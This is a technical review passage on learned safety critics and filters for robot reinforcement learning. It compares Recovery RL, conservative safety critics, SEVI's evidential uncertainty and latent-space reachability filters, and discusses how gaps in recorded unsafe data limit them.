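A designer could also include ice in the abstraction from the start. The rule would then be u(u + 1) ≤ d, and the highest safe speed at 54 cells would fall from 9 to 6, even on dry floors. A cautious abstraction also helps only against dangers somebody has thought of.

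A critic that trains online doesn't need anyone to anticipate ice. After some crashes, its risk estimates rise in the states that led to them, whether the cause was ice, worn tyres or a heavier load. This is an advantage over a fixed shield, which would allow the same crash every time.

The critic gains this advantage only after the first crash, because a critic trained on a dry floor makes the same mistake as the shield. Adapting may also take many crashes. In block lifting, *Recovery RL* began with 20,000 offline transitions. If the braking robot's buffer were that large, ten icy crashes of seven moves each would make up 0.35% of it. A training batch of 1,000 transitions would contain three or four of these icy moves on average, alongside dry-floor records that contradict them. If the robot's inputs don't show whether the floor is icy, the critic can only learn an average of the two outcomes.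 And with a discount that limits the warning to five moves, even a fully adapted critic would be of little use to a robot that needs 20 moves to stop.

An engineer who understands the first crash can double every stopping distance at once, including those for speeds at which the robot has never crashed. So the comparison depends on whether anyone can diagnose the change and on how serious a crash would be. *Recovery RL* found that online updates matter much less than pretraining, but it tested this in an environment that stayed the same, so the finding doesn't settle the question.

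Heck and colleagues prove that a shield that adds newly allowed actions at every step of a run can let an unsafe policy through, even if each version of the shield is safe on its own. In the corridor example, the shield starts by allowing only safe doors. If the robot enters the left corridor and proposes the dangerous door, the shield can allow it, since the total risk across both corridors would be 50%. If the robot had entered the right corridor instead, the shield would have allowed the dangerous door there for the same reason, so the robot's actual risk is 100%. Heck and colleagues avoid this by updating the shield only between runs, whereas *Recovery RL* updates its critic after every action.

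### Substitute or separate tool

The critic also works where nobody can compute a shield, because it needs no model of the environment. *Recovery RL* argues that dynamics and constraints often cannot be specified exactly for images, but its critic could still learn from images. In block lifting, the method still performed well with 1,000 offline transitions instead of 20,000.

A learned critic is a poor substitute for a shield when someone can write a conservative abstraction that leaves the robot enough freedom. The critic needs recorded violations to approximate a rule that a program can compute, and it lacks the shield's proof. When nobody can write such an abstraction, the realistic alternatives to a critic are an unfiltered learner, a human supervisor, or not using the robot for the task. The critic is therefore a "non-formal alternative" to the shield only in the sense that it fills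 the same place in the control loop.

Goodall and Belardinelli's framework covers the cases in between. One version of their filter computes the risk from known transition probabilities, another estimates those probabilities from data, and a third learns the risk directly. All three have the same structure, but the strength of the guarantee depends on what the designer knows.

Many robots face both dangers that are easy to model, such as a gripper leaving its workspace, and dangers that are hard to model, such as a block toppling. A designer could use a shield for the first kind and a learned critic for the second, but the order matters. If the shield comes last, the workspace guarantee still holds, because the proof covers actions from any source, including a critic combined with a recovery policy. If the critic comes last, the recovery policy could replace an action that the shield had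 approved with one that takes the gripper out of its workspace.

A shield that acts last may override a recovery action that would have kept a block upright. This order gives the workspace limits priority over the blocks, even if the designer doesn't consider the limits more important. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of safety methods for systems that plan with learned models, argues that formal guarantees under an abstraction, robustness to bounded disturbances and good results on hardware should not share one safety label. For this gripper, the designer could claim a proof for the workspace limits but only a measured failure rate for the blocks.

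## How missing data on unsafe events limits the critic

Any failure rate a designer measures for the blocks depends on the topplings the critic learned from. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) notes that a learner whose only information is a yes-or-no failure signal must fail a few times before it can avoid failing. With offline data, those failures happen before training, when a person can supervise them, but the critic then learns only from the failures that somebody recorded.

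Coverage is how well the training data represents the states and actions for which the critic must give an estimate. The filter needs an estimate for every action the task policy proposes, and the recovery policy needs estimates for the actions it might substitute. Training also needs one for the next action a′ in every target, an action that may be missing from the data. A large dataset can still have poor coverage, since ten thousand recordings of the same collision add little to the first hundred. Convergence proofs also depend on coverage, and the one by Goodall and Belardinelli applies only to states that the learner visits infinitely often.

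In the Bellman equation, the label c = 1 is the only term that introduces risk. When c = 0, the target is γ_risk times another estimate. So if the data contains no violations, a critic that outputs 0 for every state and action fits it perfectly.

### Violations that nobody recorded

A household robot may have recordings of collisions with chairs and walls but none of falls down stairs. In some recorded runs, it passes the top of the stairs and turns away. The transitions near the stairs are all labeled 0, so with a γ_risk of 0.8, each target is 0.8 times the critic's risk estimate for the next state. If the untrained critic outputs 0.4 for these states, the targets fall to 0.32, then 0.26, and continue towards 0.

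The data doesn't include driving straight over the edge, so the network estimates its risk from similar recorded actions, whose estimates are now close to 0, and the filter allows it. More recordings of careful driving near the stairs make this worse because they push the estimates even lower. If no recorded run went near the stairs, the error could go either way, with a low estimate if the network treats the stairs like carpet and a high one if it treats them like a wall.

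In *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline*, Xue, Yuan and colleagues (2026) took recordings for 17 simulated tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, a standard collection of test problems, deleted all the unsafe data, and trained six existing methods on the rest. The best method was safe in three tasks, and two methods were not safe in any. One of those two imitated the recorded actions, so imitating safe recordings does not guarantee a safe policy. Xue and colleagues attribute the failures to states where no violation has happened yet but one is inevitable.

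### The last moves before a crash

People stop a robot when it gets too close to something, so recordings contain such doomed states. For example, if the braking robot is at speed 3 with one free cell left, it will crash on its next move, so the action that brought it there should have the value 0.8², or 0.64.

If the operator switches the robot off at this point, no recorded transition starts from the doomed state, so training never corrects the critic's estimate for that state. The target for the previous action is then 0.8 times that estimate. If the software instead logs the switch-off as an ordinary end of the episode, the target is 0, and the critic learns that approaching a wall this way is safe.

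A gap in the middle of a run also usually makes the critic's risk estimates too low in the last states where the filter can still prevent a crash. The label from a crash passes back one transition at a time, so if the camera drops out for the three moves before it, information about the crash reaches earlier moves only through the network's generalisation.

Xue and colleagues show the effect with a simulated four-legged robot that had to run around a circle without crossing boundaries on its left and right. When one existing method was trained without unsafe data, its value function could not distinguish recorded states in which a crossing had become unavoidable from the others, and the robot often crossed the boundaries. The same method did far better with a large amount of unsafe data.

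### Escapes

A dataset can contain many crashes but no examples of avoiding one, which can make the critic rate safe actions as dangerous. Suppose a robot without momentum moves one cell per step, and every recording shows somebody steering it straight into a wall. If training takes a′ from these recordings, the critic assigns 0.328 to a move that starts five moves before the crash, and higher values to later moves. A filter with a threshold of 0.3 would reject all of them, even though the robot could turn away until the last move.

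If a′ comes from the recovery policy, the critic can underestimate risk. The policy picks the action with the lowest predicted risk, which may be a turn that was never recorded, since no crash ever raised its estimate. The critic then rates the approach as harmless because it assumes the robot can escape by making that untested turn. The assumption is correct for this robot, but it would be wrong for a robot with momentum or one in a dead end.

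Some researchers therefore collect recovery data separately. *SEVI* (Shithil and Liu, 2026) trained a recovery policy on trajectories that start close to a failure and lead back to safety. Operators used remote control to record 150 of these trajectories for each simulated task and 200 for a real robot arm that plugs in a USB connector.

Li, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Failure-Aware RL*, did the same with 120 scripted escapes per simulated task. They then replaced the recovery policy with a planner that searched for escapes in a learned model. In a task where the robot kicks a ball towards a goal, failed training episodes rose from 879 to 2,023. Li and colleagues say this is because the demonstrations show escapes that planning alone would struggle to find. In the other three tasks, failures rose by only 11 to 17%.

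Planning did better than the trained network in the block-lifting tasks of *Recovery RL*, perhaps because the network had no demonstrations of escapes to learn from.

### Situations that only a better policy reaches

Data recorded before training can't contain situations that only a competent task policy reaches. For example, a gripper that has not learned to lift a cup cannot drop it from a height. The first successful lift leads to states that are not in the data, so the critic's target for the lifting action is 0.8 times an arbitrary number between 0 and 1.

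Online training corrects underestimates of risk better than overestimates. If the estimate is too low, the lift goes ahead, the cup may break, and the critic learns from the accident. But the filter blocks the lift when the estimate is too high, so the robot never reaches those states and no new data corrects the mistake.

Shithil and Liu measured how well a critic of the kind used in SQRL works in unfamiliar situations. Their score averages the share of unsafe runs the critic flagged and the share of safe runs it did not flag, so guessing scores 0.5. In a simulated task where a robot removes the middle block from a stack of three, the score fell from 0.85 to 0.66 when the researchers changed the camera angles and the position of the stack. The critic missed 39% of the unsafe runs, up from 23%, and flagged 29% of the safe ones, up from 7%. On a real robot, new objects and rearranged cables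 lowered the score from 0.70 to 0.58.

The training data can also fail to match the actions a critic must judge when it comes only from a cautious policy. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) describes a critic trained on a safety policy's own actions. Its training data contains few or no examples of actions a task policy might propose, such as dragging a bag along a table, although the filter has to judge them.

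Keeping the task policy close to the recorded behaviour could avoid these situations. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) lists this as one of three goals for policies trained entirely on recordings, along with performance and safety. However, this restriction also limits how much a robot can learn to improve on the recorded behaviour.

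### What the staged accidents covered

The table shows how much unsafe data the critics in *Recovery RL* started with.

| Task | Offline transitions | Transitions with a violation | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation 1 | 8,000 | 455 | 5.7% |
| Navigation 2 | 8,000 | 778 | 9.7% |
| Maze, position known | 10,000 | 1,163 | 11.6% |
| Maze from images | 20,000 | 3,466 | 17.3% |
| Block lifting | 20,000 | 363 | 1.8% |
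| Block lifting with moving arm | 20,000 | 896 | 4.5% |
| Physical robot with camera | 6,000 | 649 | 10.8% |

For the mazes and the physical robot, the researchers steered towards the nearest obstacle, as in the navigation tasks. In block lifting, a simple controller moved the gripper towards the red block and added random noise to its movements once it was close enough to make toppling likely.

Data collected by steering at the nearest obstacle contains mainly one direction of travel from each position and hardly any last-moment escapes. In the simple navigation maps, this was enough for the pretrained critic to rate moving down as more dangerous than moving up when the point was directly above a wall. It could probably learn this from other positions, where moving up had not led to a collision for a long time.

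The researchers designed their data collection to topple blocks, so any collisions with the moving arm in the offline data probably happened by chance. The paper doesn't report how many there were. If there were few, that may be one reason the critic missed so many dangers in that task.

To collect such data, the researchers had to know that the danger came from the obstacles, where the obstacles were, and that blocks tend to topple when a gripper fumbles near them. This knowledge is part of a specification, since it lists the harms and roughly where they happen. It isn't a safety abstraction, because nobody had to write down how far a block can tilt or how it slides. Designers of a learned critic don't have to model the motion, but they still have to know how things go wrong.

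Recordings capture accidents that nobody foresaw, but somebody still has to recognise them as accidents. In block lifting, the label marked only tilted blocks as unsafe, so if the gripper had crushed an upright block, the transition would have been labelled safe.

Block lifting still worked with 1,000 offline transitions, but performance dropped significantly with fewer. If those 1,000 had the same share of violations as the larger set, they included only about 18. So a few examples can be enough if the person collecting them knows where violations are likely. The test varied only the amount of data, not the kinds of accident in it. Removing every case of a block toppling to the left, for instance, would have tested coverage more directly.

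### How much clean runs can show

Some accidents are so rare that a dataset will probably miss them unless someone deliberately looks for them. If one kind happens in 1 of 10,000 runs, 1,000 recorded runs have a 9.5% chance of including it. Collecting 20 examples would take about 200,000 runs.

Runs without violations are also weak evidence that the risk is low. If each run independently has a probability p of a violation, the chance that n runs are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%, which is about 3/n because ln 0.05 ≈ −3. After 100 clean runs, the bound is therefore about 3%. Supporting a claim of at most 1 violation in 10,000 runs at the same confidence level takes about 30,000 clean runs.

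A run of the USB task lasts up to 12 seconds, so 30,000 runs would take up to 100 hours of continuous movement, plus the time to reset the connector. Shithil and Liu evaluated each final policy over 50 runs. Even if all 50 had been free of violations, the upper bound on the violation rate would be 6%. A single violation in 30,000 runs would raise the bound to 1.6 in 10,000, and the team would need about 47,000 runs in total, with no further violations, to bring it back to 1 in 10,000.

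The calculation also assumes that nothing changes between runs. But the task policy changes constantly during training, so last week's clean runs are evidence about an older policy. Likewise, 30,000 runs in one room provide little evidence about the room next door. The shield for the water tank needs no such trials because, if the abstraction is right, its proof covers even water levels that nobody has observed.

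### A speed that is missing from the data

Suppose the braking robot's recordings include only speeds up to 5 and its task policy later learns to drive at 10. For speeds 1 to 5, the robot needs 1, 3, 6, 10 and 15 free cells. Assume the critic has learned these limits perfectly, ignoring the effects of the discount.

The shield's rule, u(u + 1)/2 ≤ d, requires at least 55 cells at speed 10. A network has to extrapolate from the recorded speeds, and its training doesn't specify how. For tasks without images, *Recovery RL* used critics built from piecewise linear units, so far from the data the quantity behind their risk estimates changes linearly. One plausible network would therefore extend the limit at its rate between speeds 4 and 5, which is five cells per unit of speed.

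| New speed | Cells needed | Straight-line continuation |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15 | 15 |
| 6 | 21 | 20 |
| 8 | 36 | 30 |
| 10 | 55 | 40 |

With this network, the filter would accept speed 10 at a distance of 40 cells. Braking as hard as it can, the robot would cover 10, 9, 8, 7 and 6 cells in its first five moves and hit the wall on the sixth at speed 5. Another network might fit the recordings just as well but reject speed 10 at every distance. A million more transitions at speeds up to 5 would not help to choose between the two networks.

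The error can also spread to speeds that the data covers. Suppose a recorded action at speed 5 leaves the robot 15 cells from the wall, and training draws the next action from a task policy that accelerates to 6. Accelerating is fatal because stopping from speed 6 takes 21 cells. If the network's uncorrected estimate for accelerating is 0.05, the target for the recorded action is only 0.04. If the recovery policy chose the next action instead, the robot would brake to speed 4, which the data covers.

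The rule extrapolates because it follows from how the robot brakes. The rule would also be wrong at speed 10 if the brakes overheated above speed 7, but an engineer can see that it assumes the same braking at every speed and can test that assumption with a few hard stops on an empty track. To correct the critic, by contrast, the engineer would need recorded crashes at high speed.

### Where unsafe data comes from

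In simulation, researchers can collect failure data without breaking anything. For each simulated task, Li and colleagues added noise to a pretrained task policy to produce between 20,000 and 200,000 transitions with failures like those the policy would cause during further training. Using the resulting critic and a recovery policy reduced failed episodes by 44% on average compared with training without them. Their critic predicts a few steps ahead with a learned model. Replacing it with the critic from *Recovery RL* increased failures by between 14% and 92%, so the way a method uses its data also matters.

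A critic trained in a simulator inherits the simulator's errors. If a cup topples in simulation but would slide in reality, the filter becomes too cautious, and in the reverse case it misses real dangers. A simulator that reproduces contact accurately is itself a model of the environment, although it may not be conservative or simple enough for computing a shield.

Staging failures on the real robot avoids the simulator's errors. Li and colleagues guided a robot arm by remote control into failures they expected it to encounter. They recorded 40 to 80 trajectories each of failures, escapes and ordinary task attempts, and collecting each type took 10 to 20 minutes. Over three real tasks, their method reduced failures by 73% compared with unfiltered training.

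Spending an hour collecting examples of failure is reasonable when the failure is a ball rolling out of bounds. But nobody would stage a collision between a car and a pedestrian, and an operator who deliberately crashes an expensive robot will probably do so slowly.

Staging can also distort the estimated probabilities. The gripper's push from earlier topples the cup in 20 of 100 attempts and has the value 0.16 if harmless actions follow. A collector who is short of accidents might keep all 20 and discard 60 of the 80 attempts in which the cup stayed upright. The critic would then learn a value of 0.8 · 0.5 = 0.4, and with a threshold of 0.3 the filter would reject a push that it should accept. The error comes from selecting attempts by their outcome; recording many dangerous actions would not cause it by itself.

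Data from a robot's earlier tasks already includes accidents, so reusing it requires no new ones. *Recovery RL* suggests doing this, since the data doesn't have to show the current task, but its experiments used deliberately staged accidents instead. Old data mostly covers the situations the robot encountered in the old task, and it may need relabeling if the new task has different constraints. In Srinivasan and colleagues' experiments, a four-legged robot with a critic trained on an easier task fell less often than one without a critic, but it still fell.

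Expert demonstrations are the safest recordings, but they contain few or no violations. To compensate, *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) lowers the predicted reward in states that the demonstrations don't cover. It lists the method's reliance on the coverage and quality of the demonstrations as a limitation. Other researchers have responded to the same problem by building critics that deliberately overestimate risk or measure their own uncertainty. Shithil and Liu's measure of uncertainty, for instance, fell as they trained on 20, 100 and then 200 failures from one region.

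Xue and colleagues generate the missing unsafe data. They train a model of the robot's motion on safe recordings and give a language model a written description of the constraint, which it turns into a program that labels states as unsafe, including some that are only close to unsafe. The researchers check the program against up to 100 real unsafe examples and make sure it doesn't flag too much of the safe data. They then simulate short continuations of the recorded runs, with noise added to the actions, and keep those that end in a violation.

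With this data, a method that had been safe in none of the 17 tasks became safe in 15, but its average normalised reward fell from 0.50 to 0.14. Longer simulations reduced safety in the navigation tasks, where the motion was harder to learn.

The written description replaces the person who steers at obstacles, so people again supply part of the specification. The motion model still depends on the recordings. It can predict that a robot will enter a forbidden area, because the robot moves there as it does anywhere else. But if every recorded cup stayed upright, the model has no data on how a cup falls.

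## Overestimating risk and measuring uncertainty where data is thin

A plain critic estimates the risk of every action, but its estimate doesn't show how many recorded transitions support it. To address this, Bharadhwaj and colleagues trained the critic in 2020 to overestimate the risk of actions that the data covers poorly. Later methods add a second number that measures how much data supports the estimate.

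### An extra term in the loss

Conservative Q-learning is a method for learning from recordings that deliberately underestimates the reward of unrecorded actions. Bharadhwaj and colleagues reversed its sign and applied it to risk. Their loss is

w · (average Q_risk of recorded actions − average Q_risk of the task policy's actions) + ½ · average of (Q_risk − y)²

The squared term is the plain critic's loss, with y as the target. The term weighted by w lowers the estimates for actions in the data and raises them for actions the current task policy would choose in the same states.

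If the critic were a table with a separate entry for every state and action, the loss would be smallest at

Q_risk(s, a) = y + w · ( π(a | s) / d(a | s) − 1 )

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the task policy chooses action a in state s, and d(a | s) is the action's share of the recordings in that state. Suppose that at one spot near the stairs, the household robot turned away in 80% of the recordings and rolled slowly forward in 20%, while its task policy now chooses each half the time. With w = 0.5, the value used in the experiments, the estimate for rolling forward rises by 0.75 and the estimate for turning away falls by 0.19. If no recording contains an action, such as driving over the edge, its estimate rises to the cap of 1. This corrects the plain critic's mistake at the top of the stairs, provided the task policy proposes driving over the edge while the critic is training.

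The overestimate, 0.28 in this example, holds only on average over the task policy's actions. A filter evaluates actions individually, though, and the estimate for turning away ended up below its target. The extra term also uses only recorded states, so it affects estimates for an unrecorded room only through the network's generalisation.

The method has no recovery policy. Like SQRL, it draws a new action from the task policy when the filter rejects one. It draws up to 100 times and takes the candidate with the lowest estimate, even if that estimate is above the threshold. The threshold itself changes during training:

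ε = (1 − γ) · (χ − failure rate in the last round of episodes)

The designer chooses χ, the acceptable failure rate per episode. With γ = 0.99 and χ = 0.05, the threshold is at most 0.0005. It starts at 0 because the algorithm initially assumes a failure rate of χ, and it turns negative whenever the failure rate in the last round exceeds χ. A network rarely outputs such small numbers, so in many states the robot probably takes the candidate action with the lowest estimated risk. Only the ranking of the actions matters in those states, which could explain why Bharadhwaj and colleagues saw nearly the same performance with w at 0.05, 0.5 and 5.

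### The bound on the failure rate

Bharadhwaj and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the failure rate per episode after each policy update is at most

χ + ζ − Δ / (1 − γ) + √(2δ) · γ · b / (1 − γ)²

ζ is the error that comes from estimating the previous policy's failure rate on a limited number of episodes, and Δ is the critic's average overestimate. δ limits how far one update may change the policy. The last quantity, b, is the largest average change in risk, in any state, that the new policy's actions bring compared with the old policy's. A larger overestimate lowers the bound, and if Δ is large enough, the failure rate stays below χ.

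The published settings, γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, are far from meeting that condition. The only general upper limit the paper gives for b is 2, so the last term can be as large as 2,800, which is too large to give a useful bound on a probability. Cancelling it would take an average overestimate of about 28, but the critic's output is capped at 1. With b = 2 and no overestimate, reducing the term to 0.05 would require δ to be about 3 · 10⁻¹², so each update would barely change the policy. In practice b may be much smaller than 2, but it would have to be below 0.0007 for the last term to drop below 1.

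The proof also assumes that every executed action has passed the filter, which is false whenever all 100 candidates fail and the method executes the one with the lowest estimated risk. Bharadhwaj and colleagues note that without the 100-draw limit, a critic that greatly overestimated risk would reject every action and the robot would never move. They acknowledge that the method violates the bound early in training, while the critic is still inaccurate. Under a second theorem, total failures grow no faster than the square root of the number of transitions if χ shrinks over time. The theorem's constant contains the number of states times the number of actions, which is infinite for a robot with continuous joint angles.

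The experiments are stronger evidence than the theorems. They covered five simulated tasks, including a car that avoids traps, an arm that pushes an upright block, and a four-legged robot that learns to walk. The method reduced failure rates during training by up to 50% compared with earlier safe-exploration methods, with similar or better task reward. One competing method, which measured uncertainty by the disagreement among 20 critics, also reached almost no failures, but took longer to do so.

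Even with χ = 0, the robots failed quite a few times at the start. The average failure rate dropped below the chosen limit after about 500 episodes. Overestimating risk therefore helped least at the beginning, when the critic had the least data. Adding 1,000 labelled transitions before training the car reduced its failures considerably.

### A separate number for missing data

Shithil and Liu's method, SEVI, treats risk and uncertainty separately. It uses a technique from *Deep Evidential Regression* (2019), in which a single network outputs the parameters of a distribution instead of one value. SEVI evaluates each recorded transition and each proposed action this way.

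1. It computes the usual Bellman target with γ_risk = 0.99, limits it to between 0.01 and 0.99, and converts it to log-odds, z = ln(y / (1 − y)). A risk of 0.5 becomes 0, and a risk of 0.12 becomes −2.
2. The critic outputs four numbers, m, ν, α and β. The expected log-odds are m, and ν measures how much evidence supports m. The other two describe how noisy the targets are.
3. Converting m back to a probability gives the predicted risk. The epistemic variance, meaning the uncertainty due to lack of data, is β / (ν(α − 1)).
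4. Training fits the distribution to the targets and adds a penalty, |z − m| · (2ν + α), for claiming strong evidence when the prediction is wrong.
5. At run time, the recovery policy takes over if the predicted risk reaches one threshold or the epistemic variance reaches another. SEVI trains two critics and uses the larger risk and the larger variance.

The variance formula works like the error of an average, dividing the expected noise in a single target, β / (α − 1), by ν, so the variance shrinks as evidence accumulates. Suppose the critic outputs m = −2, α = 3 and β = 0.6 for a proposed insertion, which gives a predicted risk of 0.12. The epistemic variance is 0.3 if ν = 1 and 1.2 if ν = 0.25. The thresholds for plugging in a USB connector are 0.65 for risk and 0.45 for variance, so the recovery policy takes over only when ν = 0.25, although the predicted risk is the same in both cases.

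Shithil and Liu set both thresholds before online training, using 50 successful and 50 failed runs, and left them fixed. Raising or lowering both by 20% changed the final success rate by less than 9% in every task. The high discount factor gives earlier warnings than the settings in *Recovery RL*. In the USB task, an exact critic would reject an action that was certain to lead to a violation up to 42 moves later, or 4.2 seconds at ten moves per second. But it would also accept a steady risk of 1.8% per move, which gives an 89% chance of a violation over a run of 120 moves.

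The recovery policy learns from the remote-controlled escapes described earlier. Training rewards actions with low predicted risk and penalises departures from what the person did. The epistemic variance determines when this policy takes over, but is not used to train it.

### What SEVI's tests found

Shithil and Liu compared SEVI's critic with a plain critic of the kind used in SQRL and with an ensemble of five critics. The scores are balanced accuracies, so guessing would score 0.5. The changed conditions are the ones described earlier.

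| Task and conditions | Plain critic | Ensemble | SEVI | Unsafe runs SEVI flagged | Safe runs SEVI flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block plucking, familiar | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 92% | 6% |
| Block plucking, changed | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 73% | 12% |
| Nut transport, familiar | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 66% | 17% |
| Nut transport, changed | 0.49 | 0.59 | 0.65 | 48% | 17% |
| USB insertion, familiar | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.84 | 82% | 14% |
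| USB insertion, changed | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.74 | 57% | 9% |

SEVI had the best score in every row, but in changed conditions it still missed about half of the unsafe runs in nut transport and 43% in USB insertion. In USB insertion, it also flagged fewer runs, both safe and unsafe, in the changed scenes than in the familiar ones. This is odd for a method that reacts to unfamiliarity, because by one measure of distance the changed scenes were at least seven times as far from the training data as the familiar ones.

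When SEVI ignored the variance and used only the evidential critic's predicted risk, its balanced accuracy in the changed block task was 0.66, the same as the plain critic's. The variance must therefore account for most of the gain, though it isn't entirely clear how. Rejecting on variance as well as risk can only add alarms if the risk threshold stays the same, yet it cut the share of safe runs flagged from 28% to 12%. Something else must differ between the two versions, perhaps the risk threshold.

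Shithil and Liu trained critics on 10%, 50% and then all of 200 failures from one region of the USB task, and the variance on 50 further failures from that region fell. This shows that the variance falls as data is added in a region where the critic already has some, but not how large it is in a region with none.

The most important test is whether robots have fewer accidents while learning. On the real USB task, each method trained in three three-hour sessions. Unsafe events fell from 35 per session with the plain critic to 15 with SEVI, and the final policy succeeded in 83% of runs with SEVI, compared with 68% with the plain critic. In simulation, unsafe events fell from 220 to 154 in block plucking and from 358 to 310 in nut transport.

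Shithil and Liu label the plain-critic baseline SQRL, but it uses SEVI's recovery policy, whereas the original SQRL has none. Sharing the recovery policy makes the comparison a fair test of the critic and the rule for handing over control, but it doesn't show how the original SQRL would have performed. The baseline is closer to Recovery RL with a recovery policy trained on demonstrations.

Across the three tasks, using both risk and variance led to 23.5% fewer unsafe events than using risk alone and 31.1% fewer than using variance alone. The variance adds little computing time, since SEVI takes 2.6 milliseconds per decision on the real robot, compared with 8.2 for the ensemble. At ten decisions per second, a robot has 100 milliseconds for each, so the ensemble would also be fast enough for this task.

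### What the variance measures

Other researchers have questioned the technique behind SEVI's critic. Meinert, Gawlikowski and Lavin (2022), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Evidential Regression*, conclude that it is a heuristic and does not quantify uncertainty exactly. Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024), in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, find that such measures of epistemic uncertainty are relative, not absolute. They also describe identifiability problems, where the data doesn't determine a single value.

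SEVI's equations show how that can happen. For a given m and α, the fit to the targets depends on ν and β only through β(1 + ν)/ν. This equals 1.2 for the earlier values ν = 1 and β = 0.6, and also for ν = 0.25 and β = 0.24. Both pairs therefore fit the recordings equally well, but the epistemic variance is 0.3 for the first and 0.48 for the second. With the USB threshold of 0.45, the robot would carry out the action in the first case and hand over control in the second. Other pairs with the same fit can give any epistemic variance between 0 and 0.6.

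Only the penalty term separates these solutions. It favours low evidence wherever predictions are imperfect, so the size of the variance depends partly on how strongly the designer weights the penalty. Calibrating the threshold on validation runs corrects for the variance's overall scale, but not for a variance that is too low in one part of the workspace and too high in another.

*Uncertainty Regularized Evidential Regression* (2024) adds that these networks learn poorly where their confidence is low, which is where a safety critic most needs to learn from new data. SEVI's coverage test is somewhat reassuring, because the variance fell as the data increased. A threshold on the variance still has to be tuned, and the variance doesn't give the probability that the risk estimate is wrong.

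### Filters trained inside a learned model

SEVI's critic learns only from recorded transitions. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, first train a world model on the recordings. The world model is a network that compresses camera images into a list of numbers, the latent state, and predicts the next latent state after each action. A second network learns from labels which latent states show a failure, such as candy lying on the table.

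They then learn a reachability value inside the world model, using the discounted equation given earlier. The value is negative if the model predicts that the robot will fail whatever it does. Training also produces a recovery policy that keeps the value as high as possible. Training happens entirely in the model's predictions, so it causes no new accidents. At run time, the filter predicts the state the proposed action would lead to and switches to the recovery policy if that state's value is too low.

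On a simulated car with a known exact solution, the method used images to keep the car safe for 240 of 250 starting positions, compared with 246 for a version given the true state. In a block-lifting task adapted from *Recovery RL*, the reachability value detected the danger at step 14, when the blocks began to tip, while the failure classifier detected it at step 28, when they had fallen.

The researchers also trained an SQRL-style critic in the same world model. The task policy alone toppled blocks in 36% of 50 runs, and the latent filter reduced this to 20%. With the SQRL-style filter, blocks toppled in 28% of runs at a risk threshold of 0.1 and in 22% at 0.05, but at 0.05 the robot failed to finish in 70% of runs. The difference between 20% and 22% is a single run, so the main advantage of the latent filter here is that it never stopped the robot from finishing.

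In a hardware test, an arm lifted an open bag of Skittles. The training data contained 1,300 recordings, including 150 of deliberate spills. A poorly trained task policy spilled candy in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in 4 with it, and 3 of those 4 spills were a single piece. The filter also worked on bags of other colours.

It failed on two kinds of M&M's, whose bags are stiffer. For one of them, the recovery policy took over before the spill but couldn't prevent it. Nakamura and colleagues suspect the model recognised the new bags as candy bags but couldn't predict how they would move.

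### Counting unfamiliar states as failures

A world model can also make wrong predictions that look normal. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives the example of a model trained on recordings of a car that never enters a forbidden rectangle. When the model predicts what happens as the car drives into the rectangle, the predicted car jumps to a safe position elsewhere. That predicted state resembles the recorded ones, so checking the state alone would not reveal the error.

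Seo and colleagues therefore measure uncertainty for each combination of state and action. They train several extra networks to predict the next latent state, each as a bell curve. Wide curves that match indicate that the outcome is random but well understood, while narrow curves in different places indicate a lack of data. The researchers isolate the disagreement between networks by subtracting the average spread of the individual curves from the spread of all the curves combined.

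The threshold is set by conformal prediction, which uses held-out data to choose a cut-off with a known limit on false alarms. Each held-out run's score is a high quantile of its uncertainty values, and the threshold is a high quantile of those scores. With 99 held-out runs and a false-alarm limit of 5%, the threshold is the 95th smallest score. A new run from the same source then has at most a 5% chance of scoring above it. This limits false alarms on familiar runs but doesn't guarantee how many dangers the filter detects.

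When uncertainty exceeds the threshold, the method counts the transition as a failure and recomputes the reachability value. The filter then steers away from unfamiliar states several moves ahead, just as it does from known failures. In the car test, the filter identified 95% of the unsafe states, although its training data contained no failures. When the threshold was 0.3 higher, it identified 43%.

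Seo and colleagues also tested a simulated arm that plucks the middle block from a stack, with 1,000 runs per method.

| Filter | Runs with a failure | Runs not finished | Steps overridden |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Latent filter | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Conservative loss (CQL) | 33% | 4% | 2% |
| Conservative loss (COMBO) | 41% | 12% | 55% |
| Latent filter, disagreement counted as failure | 20% | 8% | 38% |
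| Latent filter, total variance counted as failure | 18% | 28% | 51% |

CQL is the conservative Q-learning method that Bharadhwaj and colleagues adapted, and COMBO is a related method that also uses a learned model. Both conservative filters did worse than the plain latent filter, whereas in the 2020 results a conservative critic beat an ensemble. The results may differ because the 2020 critic kept learning from the robot's own failures, which could correct its estimates, while Seo and colleagues trained on a fixed dataset. The two experiments also used different equations for the critic, so neither shows which idea is better in general.

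The uncertainty-aware filter, which counts disagreement as failure, had a third fewer failures than the plain latent filter but overrode five times as many steps. One in five of its runs still ended in failure. On a real robot arm, the researchers replayed 50 recorded action sequences that had toppled a Jenga tower, and the uncertainty-aware filter prevented more of the collapses than the plain latent filter.

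### Errors with plenty of data behind them

All these measures respond to missing data, so they cannot detect errors learned from the data. For example, the software logs the switch-off described earlier as an ordinary end of the episode, so the target is 0. After 500 such approaches to a wall, SEVI's critic would predict almost no risk for the last recorded action, with strong evidence. An ensemble's members would agree, since they all train on the same targets. A conservative loss would lower the estimate further, because the action is in the data. Seo and colleagues state that their method has the same limit, since its prediction for a familiar transition can still be wrong.

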